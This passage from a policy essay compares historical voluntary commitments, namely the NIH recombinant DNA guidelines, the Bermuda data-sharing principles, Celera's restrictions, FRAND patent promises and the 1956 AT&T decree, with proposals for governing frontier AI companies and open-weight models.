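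Scientists had good reason to take the NIH guidelines seriously, because the agency could block their use of grants over missing paperwork. Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary" but followed the guidelines anyway. In late 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. He could not use his grants for recombinant DNA research for five months while officials investigated, and they then found that his laboratory had complied all along.

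The NIH committee also gave scientists an outside opinion. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organiser, noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. The committee brought in experts who knew the field but did not compete directly with the applicant. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each AI company decides for itself whether its model has reached a dangerous threshold.

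### The threat of legislation

Scientists also feared that politicians would write the rules for them. At Asilomar, the biologist Sydney Brenner repeatedly warned that the government would step in if scientists did nothing, and in 1976 Singer wrote that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". That year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Over several years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA, but none passed.

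The threat of a strict law better explains why scientists wrote guidelines than why each laboratory followed them. Such a law would have hurt every laboratory, but a group that secretly broke the guidelines might have been the first to clone an important gene. Chemical companies had the same incentive to free-ride on their industry's reputation. In genetics, grants helped with this problem because the NIH could punish the particular institution that broke the rules.

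The NIH also relaxed the guidelines as researchers found little sign of danger, so scientists had less to gain from breaking them. Cook-Deegan thinks there would probably have been more violations if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful.

### Private companies

Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, and many people expected them to take advantage of this. According to Cook-Deegan, privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. Berg told Grace that industry conformed better than almost any university.

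His explanation is convincing. Companies had laboratories and factories in residential areas, and neighbours could have picketed or closed them if they learned that a company was ignoring the safety rules. Companies also had more money than universities for secure buildings. And if dangerous bacteria had escaped, a company that had ignored accepted precautions would have had a weak defence in court.

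The evidence is limited because it comes largely from what Berg remembered four decades later. Companies had no duty to report their experiments, so violations were less likely to come to light than at universities. It is also unclear how much the guidelines changed companies' behavior, since a company worried about lawsuits might have taken similar precautions without them. But companies at least learned from the guidelines which precautions other scientists considered adequate.

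American policy on in vitro fertilisation had a different result. For most of the period from 1980, the federal government refused to fund research on it, and private clinics did the research with their own money. Cook-Deegan notes that by refusing to pay, the government gave up its most direct way to influence the work. Funding conditions can control only researchers who need the money, so companies that don't need it must have some other reason to comply.

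### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to determine the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the work and agree how to share the results. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from its transcript, participants' notes and interviews.

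Biologists normally released data when they published a journal article. Since 1992, American funders had required genome researchers to release theirs within six months, which left time to check for errors and apply for patents. Under the Bermuda Principles, large laboratories were to put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters of DNA online, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

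John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed the rule. They were already sharing data this way in their work on a tiny worm, so their compliance was clearly due to selection rather than a change in behavior. Other laboratories had to change much more. Eric Lander's group released its mouse data about once a month, and Maynard Olson had never tried daily release for yeast.

Some scientists strongly objected. One told the meeting that many were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see their mistakes. Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a large sequencing institute, accepted that some laboratories might want to release data nightly but opposed forcing the rule on everyone.

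Supporters replied that users could ignore the rough data and wait for the finished version. Daily release would also stop laboratories from wasting money on sequencing the same stretch of DNA. It would make genes of unknown function harder to patent too, because an invention must be new and the sequence would already be public.

The rule's supporters were also concerned about concentration, though among laboratories rather than companies. The meeting's report said the rule should stop large centres from gaining "a privileged position" in exploiting and controlling the data. A small university laboratory could read a new sequence as soon as the centre that produced it could, but it still could not afford to sequence a genome itself. The rule therefore spread the use of the data much more than its production, and releasing the weights of an AI model similarly spreads the model's use more than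 the ability to build one.

### How funders enforced the Bermuda rule

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that sponsored the Bermuda meeting, together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. A laboratory that refused to share data risked losing its place in the project. According to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010), it could also expect "black marks" when reviewers judged its future grant applications.

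Germany, France and Japan had policies, in force or in preparation, that conflicted with the Bermuda rule, and each had to make an exception so that its scientists could stay in the project. By early 1998 the rule was part of formal funding policy.

Breaches were also easy to see, because each laboratory announced which part of the genome it would sequence and others could compare that plan with the data online. One American administrator called the result "punishment by public humiliation". The pressure worked partly because the people watching wanted to use the data and noticed when it was missing.

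It is harder to say how strictly laboratories kept to the one-day deadline. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the rule as "aspirational and flexible", and some participants in 1996 thought weekly release would be enough. A laboratory that took a week would have missed the deadline but still released its data far sooner than the old six-month limit required.

The Bermuda rule was therefore voluntary only in a limited sense. Scientists drafted it, and no law required them to follow it, but most could not have continued their work without the two main funders. It is the clearest example here of a written principle becoming a condition of funding.

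Open data had commercial support as well as support from charities and public agencies. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would pay Waterston's laboratory to publish pieces of gene sequences within 48 hours. Merck wanted to use many genes in its research and feared that smaller companies would patent them first. Merck was giving away something it did not sell, as Meta later did with Llama.

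### Celera's genes

In 1998 Venter started Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. Celera did not follow the Bermuda rule. It had no grants to lose, and following the rule would have meant giving away its product. Private companies had followed the NIH's safety guidelines, but those guidelines were only a modest burden.

Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. Anyone could look at the data for free after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions were temporary, because the public project resequenced the same genes and made them all freely available by 2003.

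Williams, an economist, measured how much the restrictions slowed later research. Celera was the first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study. The table compares them with 2,851 genes that the public project first released in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. The last column shows how far Celera's genes fell behind, as a percentage of the average for all genes, after adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001.

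| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 | Adjusted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a disease or trait | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Genes with a firm link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Williams (2013), the journal version of the paper, uses several methods and reports a reduction of about 20 to 30% in later research and products. That range is a fair summary, although some individual estimates fall outside it.

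### Were Celera's genes different?

One objection is that Celera's genes may have been less interesting to scientists. Some public laboratories looked for medically important genes, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease. Celera would then have been the first to sequence more of the genes that nobody had been looking for, and scientists would have written fewer papers about them whatever the terms of use.

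Williams found that this was partly true. Even before 2001, scientists had published less about Celera's genes. Allowing for this reduces the gap in later papers from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, so most of the unadjusted gap came from the choice of genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrinks less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

Counts of earlier papers can't capture everything that makes a gene promising, so Williams also compared each gene with itself over time, a form of difference-in-differences with genes in place of companies. Celera's genes became public in 2002 or 2003. Publications on them rose in the first year after release and stayed higher, whereas release would have made little difference if the genes were simply unpromising. While a gene was under Celera's terms, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a reduction equal to 45% of the average for all genes.

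The most convincing test compares Celera's genes only with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the timing was probably close to random. The genes released in 2003 eventually attracted as many new papers per year as those released in 2002, but scientists still knew less about them several years later. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions permanently delaying what scientists learned by about a year.

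The restrictions affected university research even though Celera let academics use the data for free. Some academics found the terms confusing, and one scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. To negotiate a licence for a new test, companies had to tell Celera about their idea, and Celera could then develop a similar test itself.

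Williams mentions two limits. Some researchers may have switched from Celera's genes to public ones, in which case total research fell by less than estimated. Celera may also have helped science by speeding up the public project, which moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company entered the race. The study therefore shows only that people would probably have benefited if someone had paid Celera to release its data immediately, not that they would have been better off without the company.

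Williams measures the value of open data by comparing genes under different terms of access. The comparison would work equally well if a law had forced the public laboratories to publish, so it does not show how much a voluntary promise changes behavior. Without the Bermuda rule, American laboratories would still have had to release their data within six months. The rule's own effect was to shorten that delay and discourage patents. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how quickly laboratories released data, and how often they sought patents, before and after 1996.

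### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers today resemble the biologists of 1974 in some ways. A few laboratories lead the field, and some of the people who know the technology best are worried about it. The biologists' experience also supports one idea behind the 2026 proposals for shared limits on AI, which is that a laboratory is more willing to wait if its rivals wait too. But the biologists agreed to a short pause on a few experiments, which is much easier than holding back a company's main product until it is safe.

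Asilomar is also famous partly because it worked. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Self-governance efforts were more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helped. Journals could refuse to publish forbidden genetic experiments, but AI companies don't need a journal to release a model.

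The biggest difference between genetics and frontier AI is public funding. The NIH could stop a biologist's work by withholding a grant, whereas frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Governments can attach conditions to their purchases, but a company can give up a government contract and keep its other customers. Conditions on research grants would mostly affect universities, which do not train the most powerful models.

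Biologists also had less money at stake. Some commercial interest existed from the start. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the pause, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a growing tension between safety and commerce. But Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a similar agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment supports this view.

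The results for open data may also overstate what open AI models would achieve. A scientist with an ordinary computer can read a gene sequence online at almost no cost. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run, so publishing the weights removes only one barrier. An AI company that releases its best model also creates a free competitor to its own paid service, a problem laboratories don't have when they release raw gene sequences.

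Openness was also safer for the genome project. Its scientists could publish everything because a human gene sequence does little harm by itself, and the 1974 pause covered experiments rather than the publication of data. Releasing the weights of a powerful AI model can do much more harm, so promises of openness and caution may conflict.

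## Patent licensing promises in technical standards

Companies that help write technical standards, such as those for Wi-Fi and mobile phones, usually promise to license their patents to anyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is voluntary and doesn't include a price, but American and British courts have treated it as an enforceable contract and worked out the price themselves.

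Whether the promise kept markets competitive is less clear, partly because nearly every important standard comes with one, which leaves few standards for comparison. Better evidence on open patents comes from a 1956 American decree that made AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, license its patents for free. Other companies innovated more after the decree, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the customers.

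### Why standards give patent owners power

A standard lets products from different manufacturers work together. This usually helps competition, because a small company can make headphones that work with everyone's phones. But standards often include patented inventions. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using it. Phones rely on thousands of these patents.

Before a standards committee chooses a patented invention, the patent owner has to compete with other inventors. Afterwards, manufacturers have no alternative, and the owner can charge more than the invention is worth. Economists call this hold-up. *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up* (Galetovic, Haber and Levine, 2015) illustrates it with a mine that trucks can reach only through one mountain pass. The owner of the pass promises a reasonable toll, waits until the miner has dug the shafts,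 and then raises the toll.

Suppose a committee must choose between two inventions for sending phone signals. Invention A makes each phone worth $0.50 more than invention B does, and B's owner would accept $0.10 per phone, so a manufacturer would pay at most $0.60 per phone for A. The committee chooses A, and the manufacturer spends $200 million on designs and equipment that work only with the new standard. Each phone then sells for $200 and costs another $170 to make, which leaves $30 towards the $200 million. Because the manufacturer can't recover the $200 million if it stops production, it would rather pay up to $30 per phone for the licence than stop. A's owner can therefore demand up to 50 times the earlier maximum of $0.60, although the invention hasn't improved.

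Several owners can do even more damage together, a problem called royalty stacking. If 40 of them each ask for $1, the $40 total exceeds the manufacturer's $30, and the manufacturer stops making phones. A company that foresees the problem may never enter the market, so hold-up can reduce competition even if nobody pays an excessive fee.

Manufacturers can also exploit patent owners through hold-out, which means using an invention without a licence and waiting for the owner to sue. If the most a court will do is order the manufacturer to pay the $0.60 it owed anyway, the manufacturer loses little by waiting, and the owner may accept less to avoid legal fees.

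The FRAND promise is meant to keep the price near $0.60. Owners make it voluntarily, but under the policy of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets standards, a committee must leave a patent out of a standard if its owner won't promise to negotiate reasonable licences. The owner then loses the chance of royalties from every product that follows the standard. AI companies that declined to sign the Seoul commitments gave up nothing comparable.

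### How the promise became enforceable

In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences for its patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a video standard. It wanted 2.25% of the price of each finished product for each set of patents. Microsoft sued for breach of contract. It had no licensing contract with Motorola, but Judge James Robart held that Motorola's promises to two standards bodies were contracts, which Microsoft could enforce as a user of the standards.

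He then had to decide what a reasonable price was, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Motorola had broken its promise, and his decision ran to 207 pages.

| Patents | Motorola's offer, for a $200 console | Judge's rate | Top of judge's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 cents | 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 3.71 cents | 19.5 cents |

Motorola's offer was about 23 times the highest figure that Robart considered reasonable. He allowed a patent owner to open negotiations with a high price if it acted in good faith. But Motorola had also asked courts to ban Microsoft's products, including in Germany, where Microsoft had its European distribution centre. Microsoft moved the centre to the Netherlands. In 2013 a jury found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, mostly for the cost of the move. An appeals court upheld the result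 in 2015, in a judgment that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has put online.

A British case made the bargain enforceable against manufacturers too. The American company Unwired Planet obtained phone patents from Ericsson and sued Huawei and others in 2014. Ericsson's promise to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, still applied to Unwired Planet, as Conflict of Laws' *Unwired Planet v Huawei [2020] UKSC 37* explains. In 2017 Colin Birss became the first judge anywhere to set the fee for a worldwide licence, according to JUVE Patent's *UK Supreme Court sets new standards in global FRAND litigation*.

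Huawei objected that a British court should not impose a worldwide licence because of infringement in Britain. The Court of Appeal rejected this, finding that a licence for Britain alone would not be FRAND (Mondaq's *Unwired Planet v Huawei*), and in August 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that British courts could set worldwide terms. A manufacturer in Huawei's position has to accept those terms or face a ban in Britain (Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court upholds jurisdiction to set Global FRAND licence terms* (2020)).

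Courts could enforce these promises because each owner had made a written declaration to a particular organisation, under that organisation's rules, for the benefit of anyone who wanted a licence. The declarations mainly lacked a price, and judges are used to estimating reasonable prices. A promise to make AI "open" or to avoid market concentration leaves out much more. A judge would have to decide what the promise required and who could sue before considering a remedy.

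### How courts set a rate

Judges mostly use two methods to set royalties. They can start with licences that companies have already agreed for similar patents and adjust for the differences, or they can estimate a reasonable total royalty for all the patents in a standard and give each owner a share.

The two methods can produce very different results. In spring 2026, courts in England, Germany and China ruled within two days of each other on what Samsung should pay the Chinese company ZTE. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the English judge started with ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple. He raised the rate because ZTE had been inexperienced and under financial pressure from American sanctions when it signed that licence, and he arrived at a payment of $392 million.

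The Munich court used a top-down method, which assumed all cellular patents together were worth 8% of an average $170 device, or $13.60. ZTE's share of the patents was 5.7%, which gives about $0.77 per device. The court took off 30% because Samsung sells so many phones and added 10% because it thought Samsung had negotiated badly. After further adjustments, it valued the licence at $640 million.

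WilmerHale, a law firm that has acted for companies that pay for patent licences, points out that the court gave no evidence for the 8%. This is a serious weakness because the result depends directly on that figure. At 5%, the starting rate would be $0.48. The method explains only part of the gap between the two courts, because they also disagreed about which patents an earlier licence already covered, and the Munich court had not seen the Apple licence.

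Two English courts differed even more over what Apple owed Optis, a company that owns mobile patents. The trial judge awarded $56 million and the Court of Appeal $502 million. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both awards and sent the case back for another judge to recalculate the amount (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*).

The trial judge averaged all of Apple's licences in evidence, including some he knew were poor comparisons. The Supreme Court said that averaging can't improve bad data, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026). The Court of Appeal relied partly on a licence between Optis and Google, but Google may have overpaid to avoid an expensive lawsuit. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) notes that the rate in that licence also implied total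 4G royalties of about $40 per device.

So a company can now enforce a FRAND promise, but it may spend years in court before it learns the price of a license. A large manufacturer can afford that litigation more easily than a start-up. In October 2026, the British government announced that it would explore a new procedure for setting rates, linked to the courts, and would try to make licensing more transparent, according to Brachmann's *UK Government to Explore ‘Court-Anchored’ FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases* (2026).

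The promise's reach is also growing. In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Tesla challenge the price of a package of 5G patents from many owners, even though Avanci, the company selling the package, had made no promise to a standards body itself (Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital*). Governments also disagree about whose courts should set worldwide prices. *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026) describes a pending World Trade Organization case about Chinese courts setting these prices without both companies' consent.

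### Did hold-up happen?

Galetovic and colleagues tested the theory with American price data, mostly from 1997 to 2013. They reasoned that if hold-up was slowing innovation, products that depend on standard-essential patents should have improved more slowly or stayed more expensive than similar products. They used quality-adjusted prices, so a phone that improved while its price stayed the same counted as a price cut.

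Galetovic and colleagues found the opposite. Prices of phones, computers, televisions and similar products fell faster than any others in the American economy, including those of cars and other products that use many patents but few essential ones. Prices rose in electricity distribution, which they treat as a textbook case of hold-up.

Electronics might improve quickly simply because chips do, so Galetovic and colleagues also compared digital products with one another. Those that relied on essential patents still became cheaper faster, but they may have had more room to improve. A price that falls by 20% a year might also have fallen by 22% without hold-up, and the decline would look rapid either way. According to Compass Lexecon (2022), an economic consultancy that defends Galetovic's work, critics similarly argue that the lack of evidence for hold-up is unsurprising because nobody can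 observe prices in a world without it.

Galetovic and colleagues tried to get around this by using a 2006 Supreme Court decision, *eBay v. MercExchange*, that made it harder for owners of essential patents to get courts to ban products. If hold-up had been a serious problem, prices should have fallen faster after the decision in industries that relied on those patents than in other industries. They found no such change in a difference-in-differences comparison.

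This is better evidence than the price trends, but the decision did not remove the threat. Four years later, Motorola could still seek an import ban from an American trade agency and a sales ban in Germany. If the decision weakened patent owners only a little, one would expect a small or undetectable effect on prices even if hold-up was common.

The court cases suggest that some patent owners at least tried hold-up. In the Optis case, the trial judge found that Optis had put significant pressure on small companies to accept its terms, and that no manufacturer could stay in business if all patent owners charged Optis's rates. The English judge in the Samsung case thought the threat of a ban had probably pushed up what Samsung paid other owners. The same cases also contain evidence of hold-out. Apple insisted on negotiating patent by patent and on calculating royalties in a way that left out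 the value of the standard, and the Supreme Court considered most of Apple's licences unreliable as a result. Qualcomm, however, got a high price from Apple by refusing to supply chips that Apple needed for new iPhones.

Companies rarely go to court over ordinary licences, so we can't tell from these cases how common either problem is. Galetovic and Haber (2016) quote an influential earlier paper that called hold-up "very real". The evidence supports a weaker version of that claim, which is that hold-up happens but has not stopped phones and computers from improving very quickly.

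The danger may have been small from the start, or FRAND promises may have prevented most of the harm. Galetovic and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because patent owners were making the promises throughout the period and there is no good comparison group of important standards without them. Apple entered the phone market in 2007 and became one of its leaders, which would have been difficult if established companies could have refused it a licence. But Apple also had a lot of money, and smaller entrants may have had a harder time.

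### The 1956 AT&T decree

AT&T clearly had market power in 1956. Its telephone companies, part of what was known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of American long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made over 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. Another subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor.

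The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against this. The attorney general eventually asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents. The final settlement required AT&T to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free, with exceptions for three companies that already had agreements, and to stay out of other industries. The decree was compulsory, but AT&T had helped to choose a remedy it could accept. Downs and colleagues noticed that states also tend to choose treaty terms they can accept.

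*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses patent citations as a rough measure of the innovation that followed, since inventors have to cite earlier patents that they build on. It compares 4,533 of AT&T's patents with 70,180 other patents from the same years and technical fields that had received the same number of citations before 1949.

From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited both groups of patents at nearly the same rate. They cited AT&T's patents more often from 1955, when they could already expect the settlement, until about 1960, when the average patent expired. Over that period, the decree raised later innovation by about 17%. Small young companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else.

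The ban on AT&T entering other industries might also explain some of this, since electronics start-ups no longer had to fear competition from it. But the three exempt companies (General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse) also benefited from the ban, and as a group, they and one other company that already had access to the patents did not cite AT&T more. Free licensing is therefore the more likely cause.

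Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations within telecommunications, although 42% of the patents were mainly useful there. A rival could now copy AT&T's telephone designs but had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T's telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

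AT&T's transistor licences suggest that a licence doesn't have to be free to be useful. AT&T began offering standard licences in 1952. Companies paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and AT&T soon cut the royalty rate from 5% to 2% of sales. Citations to transistor patents rose by 52%, and dropping the royalty to zero in 1956 made little further difference. This is encouraging for FRAND promises, which offer access at a moderate price. AT&T offered these terms before any court required it to, but it was involved in a lawsuit at the time and didn't want to look like a monopolist.

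### What happened when the network opened

In 1984, after another lawsuit, the government separated AT&T from its local telephone companies. The local companies then had to connect all long-distance providers equally and could buy equipment from anyone. The government had given up a similar remedy in 1956, so the breakup is a useful test of whether the closed network had been the obstacle.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) that American telecommunications patents rose by 19% compared with patents in similar technologies, with a likely range of 7% to 31%. AT&T and its successors patented about 24% less, but other companies more than made up for this. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92%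 in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Telephone technology was changing quickly in the 1980s, and some of these companies would have started up anyway. Still, the two studies are consistent. Free patents helped small companies in industries where they could reach customers, and in telephone equipment, innovation rose only once the network was open too. Opening one input does little for competition if companies can't get another they need.

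### Open models and scarce computing power

Open-weight AI models resemble the patents AT&T made free in 1956, because a company can use expensive research without paying for it. As with those patents, how much the company benefits depends on what else it needs.

A start-up that builds a tool for lawyers on an open-weight model can rent the modest computing power it needs, so it resembles the electronics companies that used AT&T's patents outside telecommunications. A start-up that wants to train a better model than OpenAI's is more like a rival telephone maker, because most of the computing power it needs belongs to a few giant companies, including competitors such as Google and Meta.

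The comparison with AT&T is too pessimistic in one respect. AT&T refused to connect its rivals' telephones, while Google rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Most developers can get computing power, but it is expensive. DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models while American export controls limited their access to chips, so a shortage of one input doesn't always keep new companies out. But both had far more money and expertise than most start-ups.

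Access to customers may be the closer parallel. When Meta changed its terms to keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp, the move resembled AT&T's refusal to connect other companies' telephones. Even a rival with an excellent free model would have lost its WhatsApp users. The Italian competition authority's order against Meta probably helped such a rival more than another open-weight release would have.

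Cloud companies could also promise to rent computing power to competitors on FRAND terms. A court could probably estimate a fair price, since a rental market already exists. But unlike a patent, which its owner can license to many manufacturers at once, a chip can serve only one customer at a time at full capacity. During a shortage, someone would still have to decide which developers got chips, even if the price were fair.
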